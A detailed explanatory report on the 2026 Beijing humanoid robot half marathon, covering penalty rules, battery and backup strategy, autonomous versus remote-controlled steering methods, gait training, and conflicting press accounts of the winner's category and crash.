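Li mentions the limit only for the autonomous group, where it also helped to define the category. If people could intervene only in four situations, an operator could not take over for a difficult corner and then hand control back to the software. The penalty for doing this is not public. The organisers could have moved the team to the remote-control category, added minutes to its time or disqualified it.

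The referee was presumably the judge in the golf cart behind each robot. Asking for confirmation before acting let the judge log the event and made it harder for a crew to invent a reason to handle the robot, but it also took time. A robot that could get up by itself had an advantage because it did not have to wait for its crew to arrive or for the judge to agree.

There is also no public information on whether lifting a fallen robot carried a time penalty, but two signs suggest it did not. Yang's report of the stricter penalties planned for 2026 mentions none for falls. The winner also fell and got help from people before it finished, and Li says it crossed the line in 50:26, which is also its official result. If both figures are exact, the organisers added no time for the help. But reporters often loosely give an official result as a finishing time, so this second sign is suggestive at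 best.

### Battery changes

The clock kept running during every kind of help. The extra cost depended on what the crew did:

| Help | Time penalty |
|---|---|
| Battery change at a supply station | None |
| Emergency battery change elsewhere | Yes, but the amount does not appear to be public |
| First use of a backup robot | 15 minutes |
| Second use of a backup robot | 20 minutes |
| Lifting a fallen robot | Not public |

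The stricter penalties promised for "on-track" battery changes probably applied only to changes made on the road away from the stations, since the rules allowed a change at a station without penalty. The organisers could check where a change had taken place because timing mats at the aid stations recorded each robot's arrival.

The 2025 rules made a similar distinction. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that any robot that "does not change its batteries at the supply station" would receive a time penalty. This must have meant robots that changed batteries somewhere else, not robots that never changed them, because the organisers advised every team to finish without a swap if it could.

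The simplest way to change a battery is to switch the robot off. Its joints then go limp, so the crew has to hold it up or lay it down, and its computers have to restart. **Hot-swapping** avoids the restart. A second battery, or a small reserve, powers the computers while the crew swaps the empty pack for a full one. If this backup supply can also power the joints, the robot can stay standing.

This probably saves an autonomous robot more time than a remote-controlled one. After a shutdown, both have to restart the gait controller and check their joints and tilt sensors. The autonomous robot also has to load its map, start its laser scanner or cameras and work out where it is on the course. Beyond the shared steps, the remote-controlled robot needs only a working radio link, because its operator already knows where it is.

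Unitree's battery stop took about 30 seconds. A robot running at the winner's average speed covers 209 m in that time. The stop would add 30 seconds to an autonomous robot's result and 36 seconds to a remote-controlled robot's, whose time is multiplied by a coefficient of 1.2.

Even so, a robot that would otherwise take 60 minutes can make up for a 30-second battery change if the fresh battery raises its average running speed by just over 0.8 percent. A team could also plan for the stop and fit a smaller battery. If a 60 kg robot carried a 6 kg pack (an assumed figure), halving the pack's weight would make the robot 5 percent lighter, so its legs would have less weight to support and move forward at every step.

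The penalty for emergency battery changes discourages teams from letting a robot run out of charge between stations. But apart from the endurance prize, the rules give a team with a quick crew little reason to build a robot that can run 21 km on one battery. This works against the organisers' aim of robots that do "not rely on constant human support", as Liang Liang put it.

### Backup robots

A team could use a backup robot at most twice. Teams registered about three robots each on average, enough for one starter and two replacements. The number may have varied widely, though, since a well-funded company could bring several spares and a student team could bring only one robot.

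The penalties had risen since the first race. TechNode reported that teams in 2025 could change batteries or pass the baton to a backup robot "subject to a 10-minute time penalty". It is unclear from this wording whether the penalty also applied to battery changes, but it probably did not, at least at a station. Tiangong Ultra changed batteries three times, which would have added 30 minutes. If its official time of 2:40:42 included those minutes, it covered the course in 2:10:42, at an average of 9.7 km/h. TechNode gives its steady pace as 7 to 8 km/h, which fits the full 2:40:42 without penalties.

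The increase from 10 to 15 minutes had a greater effect because the leading robots had become much faster. Ten minutes was about 6 percent of the winning time in 2025, and 15 minutes was about 30 percent of the winning time in 2026. With one backup and the same net time, the 2026 champion would have scored 65:26 and finished fourth at best. A team that hoped to win therefore had to use only one robot, but a backup was still a reasonable way for a team that would take three hours to reach the finish.

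Suppose that a team has a net time of 60 minutes, including the handover, and uses one backup robot. By the scoring formula, the results are:

autonomous: 1.0 × 60 + 15 = 75 minutes

remote-controlled: 1.2 × 60 + 15 = 87 minutes

The gap between them is 12 minutes, the same as without the backup. If the team needed a second backup but still had a net time of 60 minutes, and the two penalties were added together, the results would be 95 and 107 minutes.

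A crew with a broken robot had to decide whether to wait for it or replace it. For an autonomous team, a minute of waiting cost a minute, so the first backup was worth using only if it saved more than 15 minutes on the road. A remote-controlled team lost 72 seconds for every minute of waiting, so its threshold was 12.5 minutes. For the second backup, the thresholds were 20 minutes and 16 minutes 40 seconds. (This assumes that the crew was allowed to repair the robot at all.)

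The handover also took time, which reduced the saving. Someone had to bring the backup to where the first robot had stopped, stand it up and start it. An autonomous backup then had to find its position mid-course, as it would after a restart. A crew could shorten the handover by keeping the backup switched on in the vehicle, but this used some of its battery.

### Intervention and steering

A robot's category depended only on how it was steered, so an autonomous robot could fall three times, have its crew stand it up each time and still count as autonomous. Remote-controlled robots had their net times multiplied by 1.2, even if nobody touched them during the race.

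Physical help could add more time to a team's score than using an operator for the whole race. With a net time of 60 minutes, an autonomous team that used one backup scored 75 minutes, while a remote-controlled team with no penalties scored 72. The first backup and the operator added the same amount at a net time of 75 minutes, and for slower teams the operator added more.

In practice, the line between helping a robot and steering it is less clear. A crew that lifts a fallen robot also has to choose which way it faces. If the robot fell because of a loose joint or a slippery manhole cover, the direction hardly matters, since its navigation software had not made a mistake. But if it misjudged a bend and ran into the barrier, the crew corrects its navigation error by hand when they stand it up in the middle of the lane, pointing along the road. The software still has to steer the robot from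 there, but it no longer has to find its own way off the barrier.

How far a crew could move or turn a robot before letting it go is not public. Many races require competitors to resume where they left the course, and the judge beside each robot could have enforced a similar rule. Under the reported rules, the crew could stand the robot up in that bend once a referee had confirmed the fall, but could not correct its course with a joystick, even for one second, to keep it off the barrier.

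## How the robots were steered, with and without an operator

The gait controller takes a forward speed and a rate of turn, whether the command comes from an operator's joystick or a navigation program. Engineers at the Japanese company GMO built their system around this command when they entered a Unitree G1, a small humanoid on general sale, in the track races of the August 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that these two numbers were the only link between the navigation software and the software that controlled the robot's running. The team could therefore tune the running with commands sent by hand and connect the navigation afterwards.

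No half-marathon team appears to have published an account this complete. Inami and colleagues cite a magazine report on a half-marathon winner, but note that it covers the robot's hardware, not its autonomy. Makers and suppliers have described parts of their systems, and usual practice in robotics suggests how those parts fit together.

### Sensors and localisation

The autonomous robots relied on onboard sensors, vision systems and AI-based mapping, according to Digitimes' *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (2026). Engineers usually combine several sensors because each has a different weakness. Lidar measures the distance to fences and buildings by timing reflected laser pulses, and it works day or night. A camera can detect painted lines or the edge of a lawn, but it depends on the light. An inertial unit measures acceleration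 and rotation hundreds of times a second, but its errors accumulate. Satellite positioning avoids this accumulation, but trees and buildings can block the signal.

The lidar maker Hesai said that many robots used its JT series, which scans 360 degrees, according to China Securities Journal's *人形机器人半程马拉松深度复盘* (2026). Orbbec said that its stereo depth cameras were on Honor's first humanoid. That robot may not have been Lightning, since Honor calls its first general-purpose humanoid "Yuanqizai" in a recruitment notice.

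Satellite positioning was common. Qianxun, a Chinese positioning company, told Huanqiu that it had supplied more than two-thirds of the autonomous teams with kits for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If 38 percent of the 102 teams were autonomous, that is at least 26 teams. Qianxun promised centimetre accuracy, compared with a few metres for an ordinary satellite receiver. This normally requires a stream of corrections from ground stations at known positions. The company said it gave the race area priority on its servers and monitored the service throughout.

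One of the robots it equipped was Linglong, from a state-backed humanoid innovation centre. The receiver could also measure which way the robot faced, to within 0.1 degrees if the antennas were 1 m apart. Few humanoids are that broad, and with antennas 40 cm apart the error would be roughly 0.25 degrees, enough to take a robot about 4 cm off its line over 10 m.

Without an outside reference, a robot has to track its position by adding up its own movements, and running makes this difficult. Inami and colleagues found that the G1's built-in speed estimate reversed direction during part of every step, probably because the software still relied on a foot that had just left the ground. Their own estimate used the inertial unit when both feet were in the air. It measured a 400 m practice lap as 377 m. That was accurate enough for following a lane, but the same percentage error over a half marathon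 would be 1.2 km.

A map removes most of this error. In usual practice, the software predicts the robot's position from its last position and its movement, then shifts the prediction until the latest lidar scan lines up with the map. It weights each estimate by how reliable it is. Suppose that the predicted position is typically wrong by 30 cm and the lidar match by 10 cm (invented figures):

weight of the lidar match = 0.30² ÷ (0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.9

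The software moves its estimate nine-tenths of the way from the prediction to the lidar position. The result is typically off by about 9.5 cm, slightly better than the lidar alone. The software uses satellite positions in the same way. They are especially useful beside a long, uniform fence, where a lidar scan fixes the robot's distance from the fence but gives little information about how far the robot has run along it.

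Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at Tiangong's maker, described a map-based system in Beijing News' *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026), an article about the August Games. Most autonomous robots at the 2025 Games used cameras to follow the white lane lines, and many strayed. In 2026, Han said, robots carried lidar on their heads and located themselves to within centimetres by matching its readings to a three-dimensional map of the hall made beforehand.

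Cameras were still useful in the 1,500 m, where Inami and colleagues followed the lines by camera and came seventh of 35. But city streets and park paths lack the unbroken lines of an athletics track, so a map was probably more valuable in the half marathon.

### Mapping the course

To make such a map, a team usually carries a lidar along the route, aligns each scan with the one before, and ties the result to satellite positions so that small errors don't add up and distort the map. The team then marks the strip where the robot may run and often a preferred line within it. The organisers had promised to help each team with mapping, but it is unclear whether they handed out a finished map, lent equipment or only gave teams access to the roads.

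Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) describes the course as premapped and rehearsed. The main rehearsal was the full-distance run on the night of 11 to 12 April. Its results did not count, according to the organisers' release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Full-Process, All-Element Test Run* (2026), so a team was free to slow down or try a different setting. The Beijing Municipal Government lists route navigation among the things tested.

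Neither account mentions teams recording maps that night, but any robot with a lidar could have saved its scans along the whole route. Its team would then have had a week to correct the map. About 30 teams did not take part and had to rely on other visits or on whatever the organisers supplied.

The rehearsal was a better test for lidar than for cameras because it took place in the dark, and a camera set up under street lamps could behave differently in the sun a week later. Inami and colleagues had the reverse problem in August, when the indoor track was darker than the stadiums in their training images. They recorded footage there and set the camera's exposure by hand, but did not retrain the lane detector.

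Teams also practised elsewhere. The organisers opened a training camp on 8 March, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Marathon Ahead* (2026). From early March, the team behind Xingzhe Taishan, a robot from Shandong, ran it over a full half marathon on real roads every day, Huanqiu reported. The team also added sensors, which it called "ears" and "eyes", and improved obstacle avoidance. The daily runs would not have given the team a map of the race course unless it trained there, but they would have shown how often the software lost track of the robot's position over 21 km.

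### Choosing a path and a speed

Once the robot has a position, the planning software picks a point a few metres ahead on the intended path and steers towards it. A standard method called **pure pursuit** calculates the circular arc that joins the robot to that point:

curvature = 2 × sideways offset of the point ÷ (distance to the point)²

rate of turn = speed × curvature

If the point is 6 m away and 0.3 m to the left, the curvature is 2 × 0.3 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.017 per metre, the arc of a circle with a radius of 60 m. At 7 m/s the robot has to turn left at about 0.12 radians (6.7 degrees) per second. The software repeats the calculation with a new point many times a second. With a nearer point, the robot returns to its path sooner but can weave, while with a more distant one it runs more smoothly but cuts corners.

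Inami and colleagues used an extended version of this method with a point 6 m ahead, recalculated 100 times a second. Their gait controller accepted turns of up to 0.4 radians per second. This limited a robot to 4 m/s on a bend of 10 m radius, so a fast half-marathon robot needed either a wider range of turn commands or a planner that slowed it well before each sharp corner.

The speed may also depend on the robot's temperature. On the G1, software began to lower the speed limit when the electronics driving any motor passed 120°C. The planner then recalculated the turning rate so that the robot's path kept the same curvature. If it had reduced only the speed, the robot would have turned more tightly and left its lane.

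To avoid obstacles, a robot usually marks them on a small local map, tests several paths and chooses one that keeps clear of them without straying far from the route. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) connected a running G1 to a complete perception and planning system and had it avoid obstacles outdoors. Their gait controller reached 3.3 m/s, less than half the average speed of the half-marathon winner.

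### Honor, Tiangong and the Beihang team

Honor has disclosed little about how Lightning steered. Its product page lists "autonomous perception and navigation" and a motion system developed in-house, and according to the recruitment notice, the company wrote its own perception and motion-control algorithms. Neither source includes details of how the robot combined its sensors or kept to its intended path. Judging by the course and the speed, Lightning probably did both in something like the standard way, with a map and a planned line. The winner estimated its position accurately enough to follow the road at 7 m/s for most of the race, but that does not require any particular set of sensors.

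The change in Tiangong Ultra is better documented. In 2025 it followed a human pacer's radio beacon. In 2026 the version its maker entered ran without a pacer, according to China Securities Journal, and used its own sensors and software to perceive its surroundings, plan a path, avoid obstacles and adjust its gait. The newspaper credits "multi-sensor fusion localisation" but doesn't name the sensors. Zhao Wen, the Tiangong engineer, told Zhou that the team had made major upgrades to the communication and perception systems and the running control.

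The robot took over the pacer's job, so it needed a route, its position on that route and a rule for choosing its speed. The maker may have used the lidar map that Han described in August, but Han was talking about indoor races four months after the half marathon.

A team could also put its own software on a Tiangong body. Students from Beihang University in Beijing entered a Tiangong Ultra 2026 and used Tien Kung-Lab, a software framework for training the robot. They confirmed their entry only in March, according to Beihang University's *Beihang robot successfully completes 2026 Humanoid Robot Half Marathon* (2026). The students trained a running controller in simulation with recordings of human runners, tested it on the real robot and adjusted it after the pre-race trials. During the race they had to deal with obstacles, overheating motors and an unstable gait. The robot finished, but the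 university describes only its motion control, so it is unclear whether the students also wrote navigation software or steered by hand.

### Steering from a cart

In the remote-control category, a person replaced the sensors, the map and the planner. The operator watched the robot from a following vehicle and used a joystick to set its speed and rate of turn, which were sent by radio to the gait controller. The operator did not need to work out the robot's coordinates because they could see the road, the fence and the robot. Some operators may also have watched video from a camera on the robot, but race reports don't describe this.

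An operator following in a cart can judge the robot's left-right position more easily than its distance from the next bend. For an operator 30 m behind, with eyes 1.5 m above the road (assumed figures), a robot that moves 1 m sideways shifts by about 1.9 degrees in the field of view, while one that moves 1 m further ahead shifts by only 0.09 degrees, about a twentieth as much. Landmarks beside the road help the operator judge distance, but corners are harder to time if the cart falls behind.

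Delay makes it harder still. During any delay the robot continues with its old command:

distance travelled = speed × delay = 7 m/s × 0.2 s = 1.4 m

People need about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. The radio link adds a little delay, and a video feed would usually add a tenth of a second or more. The robot adds some too, because it can change direction while running only when a foot is on the ground. The total for an unexpected event could plausibly be 0.4 seconds, during which the robot covers 2.8 m.

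If the robot slows to 5 m/s for a right-angle bend but starts turning 0.2 seconds late, it leaves the bend 1 m wide of its intended line. In a passage 3 m wide, that would use up most of the room on that side. An experienced operator avoids this by moving the joystick early, since the bends are known in advance, but cannot do the same when the robot ahead falls over.

Delay also limits how sharply an operator can correct an error. In a simple model, the operator turns the robot back at a rate proportional to the heading error seen τ seconds earlier:

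rate of change of heading error = −*k* × (heading error τ seconds ago)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. The robot returns to its heading without swinging past it only if *k* × τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a delay τ of 0.4 seconds, *k* can be at most 0.92 per second, so the operator should correct a 5-degree error by turning the robot at no more than 4.6 degrees per second. A stronger correction makes the robot weave, and if *k* × τ exceeds π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

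Navigation software also has delays, but they can be shorter and more regular. In the system Inami and colleagues built, the camera took a picture every 67 milliseconds, lane detection took about 18, path tracking ran every 10 and the gait controller ran every 20. If a change on the track just misses each update, the total delay is about 115 milliseconds, in which a robot running at 7 m/s covers 0.8 m. This excludes the time the camera takes to process the image and the legs take to respond, but it is shorter than a person's reaction time alone. A person can usually recognise when another robot is about to fall, though, and may start to steer round it before it does.

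### Training the gait controller

With or without an operator, a robot needs a gait controller that follows steering commands. Teams now commonly train this controller by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. Jonathan Hurst, who helped create the two-legged robot Cassie, told Scientific American he believed Cassie's 5 km run in 2021 was the first in which a two-legged robot controlled its gait outdoors with reinforcement learning. According to the magazine, robots like Lightning were probably trained in simulation too.

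The controller is a neural network that sets a target position for each joint. The simulator calculates how the body moves as a result and awards a score. In a simplified form:

reward = exp(−(actual speed − commanded speed)² ÷ σ²) − *c* × torque²

The first term is largest when the robot runs at the commanded speed, and σ sets how quickly the term shrinks as the speed error grows. The second term penalizes torque, because the heat in a motor rises with the square of its torque, and *c* sets the weight of this penalty. A training algorithm changes the network slightly so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely, then repeats this over a huge number of steps. A fall in the simulator ends the attempt without damaging a robot.

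Inami and colleagues applied such a penalty to the hip joint that became hottest in practice runs. Before they dealt with the heat, the G1's motors shut down after about 50 m of running, and the robot fell. They also weakened the simulated motors at random as the motors warmed up, so that the network would learn to keep the robot running with less power.

The reward can lead to a gait that nobody designed. Tiangong's maker first planned for its small Omni robot to swing its arms like a human, Han told Global Times (*Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'*, 2026). Training in simulation instead produced a run with the hands near the face, which put less load on the shoulder motors. The robot won the 400 m small-robot final in August.

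Recordings of human runners often guide the training, but the amount of human data varies. Olkin and colleagues started with a single human demonstration and used an optimisation program to turn it into a library of running movements that the robot could perform. *Chasing Stability* (2025) used no human data. Its reward relied on a control Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the robot is from the desired motion that should shrink as the robot runs. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, told Zhou that "in our training, we emulated top human runners". Du may have meant recorded movements, though Honor also copied athletes' proportions when it designed the robot's long legs.

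Li reported that the Chinese company Zhishen built its half-marathon robot in a little over two months. The robot has 12 joint motors and a reinforcement-learning controller that the company adapted from its four-legged robots. Zhishen used data from real sensors to make its simulator resemble the places where its robots would run.

A real robot may not run at the commanded speed, even after success in simulation. In *SPRINT* (2026), a G1 averaged 5.03 m/s when commanded to run at 5 m/s, and 4.06 m/s when commanded to run at 4 m/s. The G1 in the Games' 1,500 m race was commanded to run at a steady 4.0 m/s for almost the whole race but averaged 3.23 m/s overall. Navigation software can measure such a shortfall and raise the commanded speed, and an operator can do the same by eye.

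A running controller also has to be trained to turn. *Push the Limit* (2026) tested a 1.8 m humanoid with commands that combined a sprint with a turn, and recorded how far it leaned and how tight a circle it ran. The controller that Inami and colleagues used for the 100 m received no turn commands in the last stage of its training because the race was straight. Such a controller would have been a poor choice for a course with 22 bends, however well somebody steered it.

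### Where steering fails

An error early in the autonomous chain affects every later step. If the localisation software estimates that the robot is 1 m left of its true position, the planner steers it 1 m too far to the right, and the gait controller follows that path normally. Wu Liang of Qianxun told Huanqiu that a robot with a wrong position estimate could stray off course or hit the fence.

In the G1's 400 m semifinal in August, lane detection looked abnormal when the team started the system, but there was no time to fix it. The robot ran diagonally across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start. Inami and colleagues suspect that a fall in morning practice had bent the camera mount, but they could not confirm this because a technical problem had left them without a log of the run.

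A remote-controlled robot can run off course because the operator misjudges a corner or because the radio link fails. Engineers usually program a robot to stop when commands cease, but a robot running at 7 m/s and slowing at 2 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds and about 12 m to stop. If the link has failed, nobody can steer it during that time.

At the half marathon, a Tiangong Ultra veered into the greenery after crossing the finish line. The cause was not established. If the robot was navigating autonomously, its planned path may have ended at the line, or it may have lost track of its position among the park's trees. The stop command may also have come too late. At the August Games, operators told robots when to stop even in the autonomous races, and officials put crash mats at the end of the 100 m track because the fastest robots could not stop immediately. The legs could also have been at fault,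 since braking is a different movement from steady running and a hot or damaged joint can pull a robot to one side.

The robot's log could narrow down the cause. If the navigation software or an operator commanded a turn towards the greenery, the fault lay in the steering. If the command was to run straight or stop, the fault lay in the gait controller or the hardware. The organisers may also have a partial record, because Qianxun fitted all 300-plus robots with shoulder badges that sent their position and speed to the timing system. This data could show where the robot left the road, but not what command the robot had received.

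## Results by category and conflicting reports about the winner

Honor's Lightning robots took the first four places. Three of them navigated autonomously, and an operator steered the fourth. Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* (2026) credits Lightning with the first six.

| Rank | Team | Robot | Category | Net time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qitian Dasheng (Monkey King) | Lightning | Autonomous | 50:26 |
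| 2 | Leiting Shandian | Lightning | Autonomous | 50:56 |
| 3 | Xinghuo Liaoyuan | Lightning | Autonomous | 53:01 |
| 4 | Jueying Chitu | Lightning | Remote-controlled | 48:19 |
| Not reported | Not reported | Tiangong Ultra | Probably autonomous | About 1:15:00 |

Xinhua's captions from the award ceremony name the three medal-winning teams and place them all in the autonomous category. *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!* (胡, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by People's Daily and Beijing Daily journalists, matches the two fastest times to their teams. The Jueying Chitu robot was the first to start and to cross the line, but the coefficient raised its time from 48:19 to 57:59.

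The top two robots' times differed by 30 seconds, about 1 percent of the winning time. Robots also started 30 seconds apart, so if the runner-up had started one place ahead of the winner, the two would have crossed the finish line together.

The time for Tiangong Ultra comes from Zhou, who names neither the team nor the category. Xinhua's captions show four teams with a Tiangong Ultra, all in the autonomous category, so this one probably navigated by itself too. It finished almost 25 minutes behind the winner. Among the four teams, Tianxiao's robot fell during the race, and the Tianyi and Tiantong crews changed batteries. The captions also show Unitree H1 robots from two autonomous teams, Hang S Sai and Hang Y Sai, crossing the finish line, but give no times.

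"Honor's robot" could mean any of several machines. The table lists four Lightnings, and Xinhua photographed a fifth, a remote-controlled one from the Pofeng Shandian team, as it finished. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the organisers had allowed no more than three teams "under the same entity" to use the same model. At least five Lightnings raced, so either more than one entity entered them or the limit applied to each category separately. A limit of three in each of the two categories would allow six, the number in Newsgd's report, but the match may be a coincidence.

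### How much of the field was autonomous

When registration closed in March, autonomous teams made up 38 percent of the field. Scientific American used the same figure after the race, and Xinhua and Zhou rounded it to about 40 percent. *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) puts the share at more than 40 percent. Human Progress, a website that collects good news, quotes a news report that refers to "nearly half of the robot entrants". Singularity Hub gives the share as nearly half in its summary of the race, but as roughly 40 percent in the text of the same article.

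Most of these figures differ by only a few teams. Of 102 teams, 38 percent is about 39, and "more than 40 percent" is at least 41. Two teams could have switched from remote control to autonomy between March and April. The autonomous share of starters would also have passed 40 percent if all 39 autonomous teams started and five remote-controlled teams did not.

"Nearly half" is harder to explain this way. If it means 47 percent, either there were about 48 autonomous teams, nine more than at registration, or 19 remote-controlled teams and no autonomous teams dropped out before the start. There are no reports of either, so "nearly half" is probably a loose description of 40 percent. Singularity Hub's summary is weak evidence for a higher share because it conflicts with the article's text.

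Some reports give the percentage for robots instead of teams. Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing*, a version of the AP report, cites Beijing E-Town as saying that about 40 percent of the robots navigated the course autonomously. About 40 teams entered the autonomous category, and fewer than half of them finished, so the figure does not mean that 120 of the 300 registered robots, many of them probably backups, ran autonomously.

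Reports also differ on the total number of teams. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) gives 112, and Newsgd gives "over 70". The organisers' count of 102 is the best supported. Newsgd's figure may come from the night rehearsal, in which more than 70 teams took part, and 112 may be a typo for 102.

### How many teams finished

Forty-seven of the 102 teams finished, 18 autonomous and 29 remote-controlled, according to the organisers' count in Ji's *一年时间，谁给机器人喂了“科技猛药”* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Kepu Shibao. *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026), an article by Global Times reporters, gives the same numbers.

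The organisers do not seem to have published how many teams started in each category, so the two finishing rates can only be estimated. If the 38 percent from registration still held on race day, they were almost identical:

| Category | Teams | Finishers | Finishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 39 (estimate) | 18 | 46% (estimate) |
| Remote-controlled | 63 (estimate) | 29 | 46% (estimate) |
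| All | 102 | 47 | 46% |

The estimate depends heavily on the number of autonomous teams. If there were 41, the rates would be 44 percent for autonomous teams and 48 percent for remote-controlled ones. If there were 48 autonomous teams, the rates would be 38 and 54 percent, and autonomy would look like a real handicap.

The groups are also small. If each team's chance of finishing was about 46 percent and the teams' fortunes were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates (the typical size of a difference due to chance) would be:

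√(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/39 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.10

Chance alone could therefore easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points or hide a real one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many teams used the same models and so had the same weaknesses.

Even if the rates were equal, that wouldn't show that self-steering was as reliable as an operator. Teams chose their own category, and those with better robots may have been more likely to choose autonomy. Their sturdier machines could have made up for navigation errors. Heat, batteries or broken joints may also have caused most of the dropouts, and these can stop a robot however it is steered. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing why each of the other 55 teams failed to finish.

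The 47 finishers are teams, and a team could finish with a backup robot, so some may have needed two or three machines to cover the distance. The finishing rate was still well above the 2025 rate of about 30 percent.

### Semafor's statement that an operator steered the winner

On the evening of race day, New York time, the news site Semafor published a short item that contradicts the official account. *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) says the winner "crashed and had to be helped by humans and was telecontrolled". It gives the winning time as under 51 minutes, which fits the 50:26 robot better than the 48:19 robot, whose time would more naturally be described as under 49.

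The claim that the 50:26 robot was remotely controlled is almost certainly wrong. Xinhua, 胡 and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues all put it in the autonomous category, as does the Chinese business magazine Caixin in *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026). AP, citing Global Times, described the 48:19 finisher as a separate, remotely controlled Honor robot. These reports are not fully independent, since they probably all relied on the organisers for the categories.

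The ranking provides a better check. If the organisers had classed the 50:26 robot as remote-controlled, its result would have been:

1.2 × 50:26 ≈ 60:31

That is slower than the times of the autonomous robots that took silver and bronze, and than the remote-controlled Lightning's 57:59, so the robot would have finished no higher than fourth. It could have won only as an autonomous entry, so Semafor's description conflicts with the official ranking.

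Semafor named no source for the claim and had not attached a correction to the item by 23 April.

### One robot model, three names

A mix-up between two robots of the same model probably caused the error. The Beijing Municipal Government calls the winner Shandian, Xinhua calls it Flash, and Caixin calls it Lightning, which are all versions of the same Chinese name.

*Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW, uses two of these names as if they belonged to different kinds of robot, calling the autonomous winner "Shandian" and the remote-controlled robot "Lightning". The article is right about which robot won and how each was steered. But a reader who then saw in Caixin that Lightning had won could easily conclude that the winner was remote-controlled.

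The team names add to the confusion. Leiting Shandian, which won silver, and Pofeng Shandian, in the remote-control category, both seem to include the robot's name, Shandian. Honor's other humanoid, Yuanqizai, also ran in both categories, so a robot's maker and model are not enough to tell how it was steered.

The word "winner" is also ambiguous, because a remote-controlled robot finished first and had the fastest time but was not the champion. A writer in a hurry could have attached details about that robot to the champion's time.

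Semafor's item does not use any of the robot's names, so it is not direct evidence of such a mix-up. The writer may instead have seen people in a cart behind the winner and assumed that one of them was steering it. But a judge followed every robot in a golf cart, so the presence of a cart does not show that a robot was remotely controlled.

### Which Lightning crashed near the finish

Semafor correctly reported that an Honor robot crashed and needed help. Semafor and several other outlets also say this robot won, but that is less certain.

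Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You* gives the fullest description of the crash, based on video. As the robot came into the final straight, it veered into the advertising boards along the road, spun full circle in the air and landed in a heap. Several men in vests ran out, one with a stretcher. The commentator waited to see whether the robot could get up by itself, but it couldn't, so the men lifted it onto its feet. It then ran on the spot.

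Running on the spot suggests that the gait controller was still keeping the robot upright but had not yet received a new forward speed. This could happen while an operator waited for the helpers to move away or while navigation software worked out the robot's position, so it doesn't show how the robot was steered. The cause of the swerve is also unknown.

According to Gizmodo, the robot in the video was the remote-controlled one that finished in 48:19, though the video's caption identifies it differently. Gizmodo also says the autonomous robot "had no such problems" but does not explain how it told the two apart.

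Other accounts identify the winner as the robot that crashed. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), citing Adeel Hassan of the New York Times, reports that the champion hit a barricade in the last stretch, fell, and got up with human help. Scientific American also reports that the 50:26 robot crashed and received help. The Next Web distinguishes the two Lightnings by their times and control methods, and reports that the winner recovered from the collision.

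These accounts outnumber Gizmodo's, but they may not be independent. Smithsonian magazine was repeating another outlet's report, and Scientific American mentions a viral clip of the robot. If the writers all relied on the same video and its caption, they could all have repeated one mistake. The Next Web also gives Lightning's running speed as 4 m/s, at which the half marathon would take almost 88 minutes, so it may have confused different robots elsewhere too.

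AP and Zhou do not say that the winner crashed. AP mentions only that one robot "bumped into a barrier". Zhou names the three medallists as Honor robots and then writes that an Honor humanoid hit a safety barrier, but does not say that it was one of the three. Chinese state media had some reason to leave out an embarrassing fall by the champion, so the absence of a fall from their reports is weak evidence that none happened.

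If Gizmodo is right, the 48:19 robot was the one that crashed, received help and had an operator, and Semafor's single mistake was to attribute all three details to the winner. If the other outlets are right, Semafor described the winner's crash correctly and was wrong only about the steering. Both robots may also have fallen, although no report describes two such falls before the finish line.

The robot that fell was probably the remote-controlled one. Gizmodo is the only outlet that addresses the mix-up directly, and its account best explains Semafor's. But this is much less certain than the winner's category. A clear image of the fallen robot's race number might settle the question, since a photo caption in Ji's article identifies the Jueying Chitu robot as number 001.

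Which robot fell makes no difference to the official order, but it affects how close the race was. The winner beat the runner-up by only 30 seconds, so if the winner fell, it would have lost the title with a slightly slower rescue. The remote-controlled robot would have had to run more than six minutes faster to win, and a fall like the one in the video is unlikely to have delayed it that long.

Whether the winner fell also affects what the times show about penalties. If it did not fall, the match between its finishing time and its official result is no evidence that crews could lift a robot without penalty. The other robot's result would be a similar clue, since 胡 and colleagues give its weighted time as about 57 minutes, which leaves little room for an added penalty. But they may have done the multiplication themselves rather than taken the figure from the official results.

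### Other crashes

Other accidents are easy to confuse with this one. AP reported that a robot fell flat at the start. A photograph in AP's *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) shows a robot hitting a board after crossing the finish line. CBS News (2026) published a Reuters photograph of staff carrying away a robot that had also crashed after the finish line. The two photographs may show the same accident, but neither caption names the robot.

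The Honor robot in Zhou's report could not stop in time, which suggests it crashed after the finish, where robots had to brake from full speed. But Zhou doesn't say where it crashed, so this could also be the crash in the video or the one in AP's photograph. In a separate accident, a different model, the Tiangong Ultra, veered into the greenery beyond the finish line.

It is also unclear which robot left on a stretcher. CBS News reported that one did after breaking to pieces in a fall, and AP photographed people carrying a robot on a stretcher after it competed. In Gizmodo's video, a man also brought a stretcher to the Lightning, but that robot got up and finished. If it later left on a stretcher, it must have broken down or crashed again after crossing the finish line.

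### What the winner's classification rests on

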